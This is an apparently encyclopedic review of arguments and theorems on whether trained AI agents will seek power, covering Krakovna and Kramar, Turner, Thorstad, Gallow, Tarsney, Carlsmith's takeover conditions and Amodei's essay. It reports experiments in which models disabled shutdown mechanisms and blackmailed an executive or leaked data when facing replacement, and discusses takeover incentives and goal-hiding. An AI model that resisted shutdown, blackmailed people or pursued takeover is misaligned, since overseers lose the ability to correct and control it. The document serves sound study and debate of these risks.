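Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the problem of unlikely permutations more directly. They consider only goals (reward functions) for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

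Suppose a trained agent faces a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else, and from which it can reach no state that it visited in training. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so we can reshuffle them and get another goal consistent with that training. Suppose also that the agent can reach *n* states to which it can keep returning, and that it is patient enough for repeated visits to count for more than a single one. Leaving ties aside, Krakovna and Kramar prove that it avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals consistent with its training, which is 99% when there are 99 such states.

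Part of this result comes from how they model shutdown. In the original theorems, the agent goes on receiving the reward of the shutdown state forever, whereas here it receives that reward only once. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the only alternative to shutting down is one state in which the agent can stay. Staying there forever is worth ten times a single visit, so the agent will shut down only if the shutdown reward is more than ten times the reward for a single visit. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens 5% of the time, compared with 50% if the shutdown reward also repeats. The proof also requires that no reward is negative, so it doesn't cover an agent that would prefer to shut down because it expects to lose a point at every step.

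Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge several simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that the agent is patient, and that the new situation is cut off from everything in training. They also assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from all the goals that fit its training, and Thorstad's objection still applies to this assumption. CoinRun suggests that the assumption is unrealistic. Most reward functions that fit the training would assign arbitrary values to screens the agent had never seen, yet the agent learned a simple goal, though the wrong one. Training can therefore produce the wrong goal without selecting it at random, and experiments on how trained systems respond to shutdown are better evidence than counts of permutations.

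### Turner's reassessment

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that presented the original theorems informally. Turner wrote that the post is correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The note came eighteen months before Thorstad's first paper on the theorems and three years before the second.

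The post gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, a reward is a signal that changes the system, and the system need not learn to pursue the reward. In a post about the follow-up paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner says that the original paper makes this mistake strongly and the follow-up less so. He now regards the study of optimal policies as a red herring for alignment. Thorstad's 2024 paper similarly distinguishes what training rewards a system for from what the system learns to optimise internally.

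Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has himself argued that misaligned AI could seek power, had raised this problem with Turner in an online discussion. Ngo thought it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. For example, an optimal human would presumably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. He also said that the goals agents learn might be very different from the reward functions in the theorems. Turner replied at the time that one has to start with a simplified model and then ask which differences from reality matter.

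Turner later commented in the discussion that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening had been a serious error. But Turner still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan with their own utility functions. How much the theorems matter for AI would then depend on whether training produces such agents, and on which utility functions it gives them.

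## Whether catastrophic power-seeking can be defended without the theorems

Years before anyone proved a theorem about it, Bostrom and others argued that AI systems would seek power. A common informal version of the case starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment and presents it as inferring Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from the premises that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that such agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree.

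### How goals go wrong

Nobody can write down exactly what people care about, so designers often reward something easier to measure. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it learned to stand the brick on its end. Another, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that, to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once.

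A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward, as the CoinRun agent did. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Either mistake might escape notice, because researchers still find it hard to read a system's goals from its internal workings, and a power-seeking system would have a reason to hide its goals. The argument is strongest when it doesn't assume that training usually fails. Tarsney's worry is that if agents tend by default to seek power, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency.

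Thorstad accepts that some of this will happen but objects to the inference about its degree. On the usual definitions, any goal that is undesirable from a human perspective counts as misaligned, even one that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. In that weak sense, the first premise is easy to believe but the second is not. The second is plausible only if "misaligned" means something like catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping, and the first premise then needs much more evidence than the examples of Lego bricks and keys provide.

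Thorstad also thinks the known failures are a poor guide to how advanced systems will behave. A badly worded goal is dangerous if the system treats the wording as all that matters, but language models understand instructions and morality too well to do that. Wrong generalisations should become rarer and milder as systems train on a wider range of situations. No known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that catastrophic power-seeking would require, and many involve very simple systems.

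### What models say and what agents do

To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. Thorstad then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o replied that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm.

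Thorstad described an atrocity to a model and asked for its view. The model's answer is good evidence against taking Russell's example as a literal forecast, but weak evidence about how agents will behave. An agent at work would have to notice for itself that a step in its plan was harmful, perhaps after hours on the task, and then accept a worse result to avoid it. Thorstad's own account of the detection problem also implies that a deceptive system would have given the same answer as a decent one.

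The lack of catastrophic examples also offers only limited reassurance. Suppose one system values finishing a task at 1 and human disempowerment at −100, while another values disempowerment at minus a billion. They will behave identically in ordinary work, where no option would disempower anyone. They will differ only if a plan that disempowers humanity would otherwise be worth more than 100 to them, and no system has yet been able to carry out such a plan. Catastrophic underweighting could therefore exist without having produced an example, although this is no reason to think it does.

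Experiments in which models act are more informative. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research had models work through simple maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instructions. In a related test at Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once its instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

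That pattern looks more like over-persistence at a task than a desire for power. It supports Goal Pursuit on a small scale, since the models kept themselves running to finish the task, but they gained only enough time for a few more maths problems.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) observed behaviour closer to power-seeking. They gave 16 models from several developers access to email in simulated companies. Models sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential information when they faced replacement or when their assigned goal conflicted with the company's. Some acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway. The scenarios were artificial and gave the models few other options, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the study weakens the inference from moral understanding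 to moral behaviour, on which much of Thorstad's answer depends.

### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

None of these experiments shows what a far more capable agent would want. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about such an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. The paper responds to Bostrom and is independent of Thorstad's critique. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. We have no reason to expect Sia to like one outcome more than another, and learning how much it likes one doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. Sia may also care about how things come about, so getting money honestly and stealing it count as different outcomes.

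In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it resources or save its life. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more options or several stages. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that allow it more choices later.

A simple case shows where the second bias comes from. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will lead it to choose *a*. If it keeps them, it gets the better of two outcomes. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, *a* with altered desires. If the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that keeping its desires is Sia's best option.

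Gallow doubts that these biases make Sia a threat to humanity. Removing humans could also remove choices, and a bias towards further choices doesn't always favour survival. Sia will probably play Russian roulette if surviving it leads to another choice and the safe option doesn't. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

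Much of this depends on the assumption that Sia's desires for different outcomes are unrelated. Even if we knew that Sia loved a world with a million paperclips, we couldn't infer whether it would like a world with a million and one. Recognisable goals have more structure, because an agent that wants paperclips, or cures for diseases, wants more of them in a huge range of circumstances, so resources are useful to it. Gallow's results show that we can't predict resource-seeking merely from our ignorance of an agent's desires, but they are less informative about agents that people train for recognisable tasks.

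Tarsney answers Thorstad directly, discussing Thorstad's 2024 working paper along with Gallow's. He agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and tries to supply part of one. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first.

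Real options usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine will choose A, because B would leave a 1 in 12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest will choose B, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

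The problem is smaller when one of the options is close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent that maximises expected utility wants, it can't do better than absolute power. Most of these agents would be tempted by it, unless they expected to do very well without it or the drawbacks of getting it were very large. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what agents will do.

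Power in Tarsney's sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and all would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and says these systems might turn out to be aligned well enough that any power they acquire is harmless.

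### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith, whose six premises Thorstad takes as the target, has also come to think that instrumental convergence needs more careful handling. In a 2025 essay that is independent of Thorstad's critique, Carlsmith admits to having left the idea "too amorphous" in some earlier work. It isn't enough that an AI has some incentive to seek power. He now lists three sets of conditions for the kind of power-seeking he worries about:

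- **Agency:** the AI makes plans, acts on them consistently, and considers plans that involve seizing power.
- **Motivation:** it cares about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it.
- **Incentives:** seeking power is its best option overall, given everything it cares about.

Carlsmith breaks the incentives into parts, which we can put into a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance of success, *A* the value to the agent of the power it would gain, *I* its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, *F* how bad it would find a failed attempt, and *S* the value of its best alternative. It will seek power if

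*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who has an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company. If *A* is 10, *I* is 4, *F* is 10 and *S* is 1, the left side is −2, so she keeps working. If success were certain and she could find a method that didn't trouble her conscience, the left side would be 10 and she would steal.

According to Carlsmith, classic arguments for AI takeover tend to assume, roughly, that a superintelligence could take over the world easily and in many different ways. It could then ignore the risk of failure and would probably find a route compatible with its inhibitions, so even a weak preference for having the power would be enough to motivate takeover. If takeover is difficult, the details of the agent's options and motives matter much more.

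Easy takeover does not refute Thorstad, however, because it raises *p* and may lower *I* but doesn't make the result more attractive. An agent that strongly objects to humans losing control by any method would still have a low or negative *A*. The disagreement is then again about whether training will reliably produce such agents.

Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that roughly meet the first two conditions, because useful AI employees would need to plan and care about results, though he is less sure about long time horizons. He finds the third condition much less clear. He considers an easy takeover by the first superintelligence disturbingly plausible if progress is extremely fast, but thinks somewhat weaker AI systems might help prevent it. Humans would then depend on those systems not to join forces against them or stop following instructions one by one. Carlsmith thinks this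 broader kind of vulnerability will be much harder to avoid.

### Do current models count against the claim?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes misaligned power-seeking seriously as a risk but rejects the view that it is inevitable. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he writes that this view has a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers find them to be much more psychologically complex. This resembles Thorstad's point that agents have several goals, but Amodei's argument is separate and draws on experience of building such systems.

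Critics replied that facts about current models can't refute a claim about far more powerful ones. They argued that a system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, or that someone else could build a stronger system that did seek power. A defender of Amodei answered that training might make a programming agent write good code without making it care about maximising the chance that the code gets written. The agent could understand an argument for taking over the world without wanting to act on it.

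The critics are right that the behaviour of weak systems doesn't settle how strong ones will behave. But if good behaviour in current models is no evidence against the claim, then resistance to shutdown in the same models is probably not much evidence for it.

*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong forum discussion, raises a different objection, that single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion and not a hidden assumption. The argument is that if an agent values several things, and the benefit of having more of each levels off at a different rate, the agent will eventually spend almost all its resources on the one whose benefit levels off most slowly.

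For example, suppose an agent gets a value of −1/*x* from giving *x* units of resources to humans and −1/√*y* from spending *y* units on a project of its own. When it spends 100 million units on the project, it does best to give humans about 1.4 million, or 1.4% as much. When it spends a trillion, it does best to give humans about 1.4 billion, or 0.14% as much. The agent looks more single-minded in the second case, yet humans receive a thousand times more. The calculation assumes that the agent already controls all the resources, so it doesn't show that the agent would seize them.

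### The burden of proof

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued with Thorstad about how much evidence such claims need. The main exchange was about the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for a very long time. Longtermists use it to argue that reducing risk today is enormously valuable. Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objected that they need not be conclusive, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

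In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a reply posted on the blog Reflective Altruism on 26 December 2025, Thorstad (2025) argues that one can't rescue a claim that is implausible at the outset and short of evidence just by assigning it a modest probability. The post mentions AI risk only in passing, as another claim that Thorstad places in this category. Anyone can invent a high-stakes scenario, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and Thorstad would give that one a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thorstad argues that most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities because they are incompatible with each other, so anyone who wants to give one of them 1% needs to justify that figure.

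Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the true figure was negligible. He also rejected the idea that sceptics are right by default until the other side has argued at length, since Thorstad's own very low estimates rest on assumptions that others find implausible. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has any reason to bring about the carol scenario, which is also far more specific than the time of perils.

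In a later reply, Thorstad explained that he doesn't state his own probabilities in academic papers because the arguments in them don't justify a particular number. Most of his academic readers are even more sceptical than he is. An editor at one journal rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems partly for fear that publishing it might legitimise the arguments it criticised.

A modest probability could justify concern about AI takeover without any assumptions about the far future. A 1% chance of a takeover that killed everyone would mean an expected loss of about 80 million of the people alive today. With a chance of one in a million, the expected loss would be about 8,000. So Yetter-Chappell's point about expected value is correct, but it matters a great deal which probability we use, and we can't get that probability from expected value theory. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that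 the first superintelligent agent would show power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. He does not argue that the chance is that high, and an agent with those tendencies would still have to succeed in taking over.

Thorstad is right that people who give a figure of 1% or 50% should defend it, and so should anyone who gives one in a million. A takeover differs from the carol scenario because there is a known reason why power would be useful to many agents, and experiments have already found models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to pursue their goals. These points make a negligible probability hard to defend by default, but they don't establish whether the right figure is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand.
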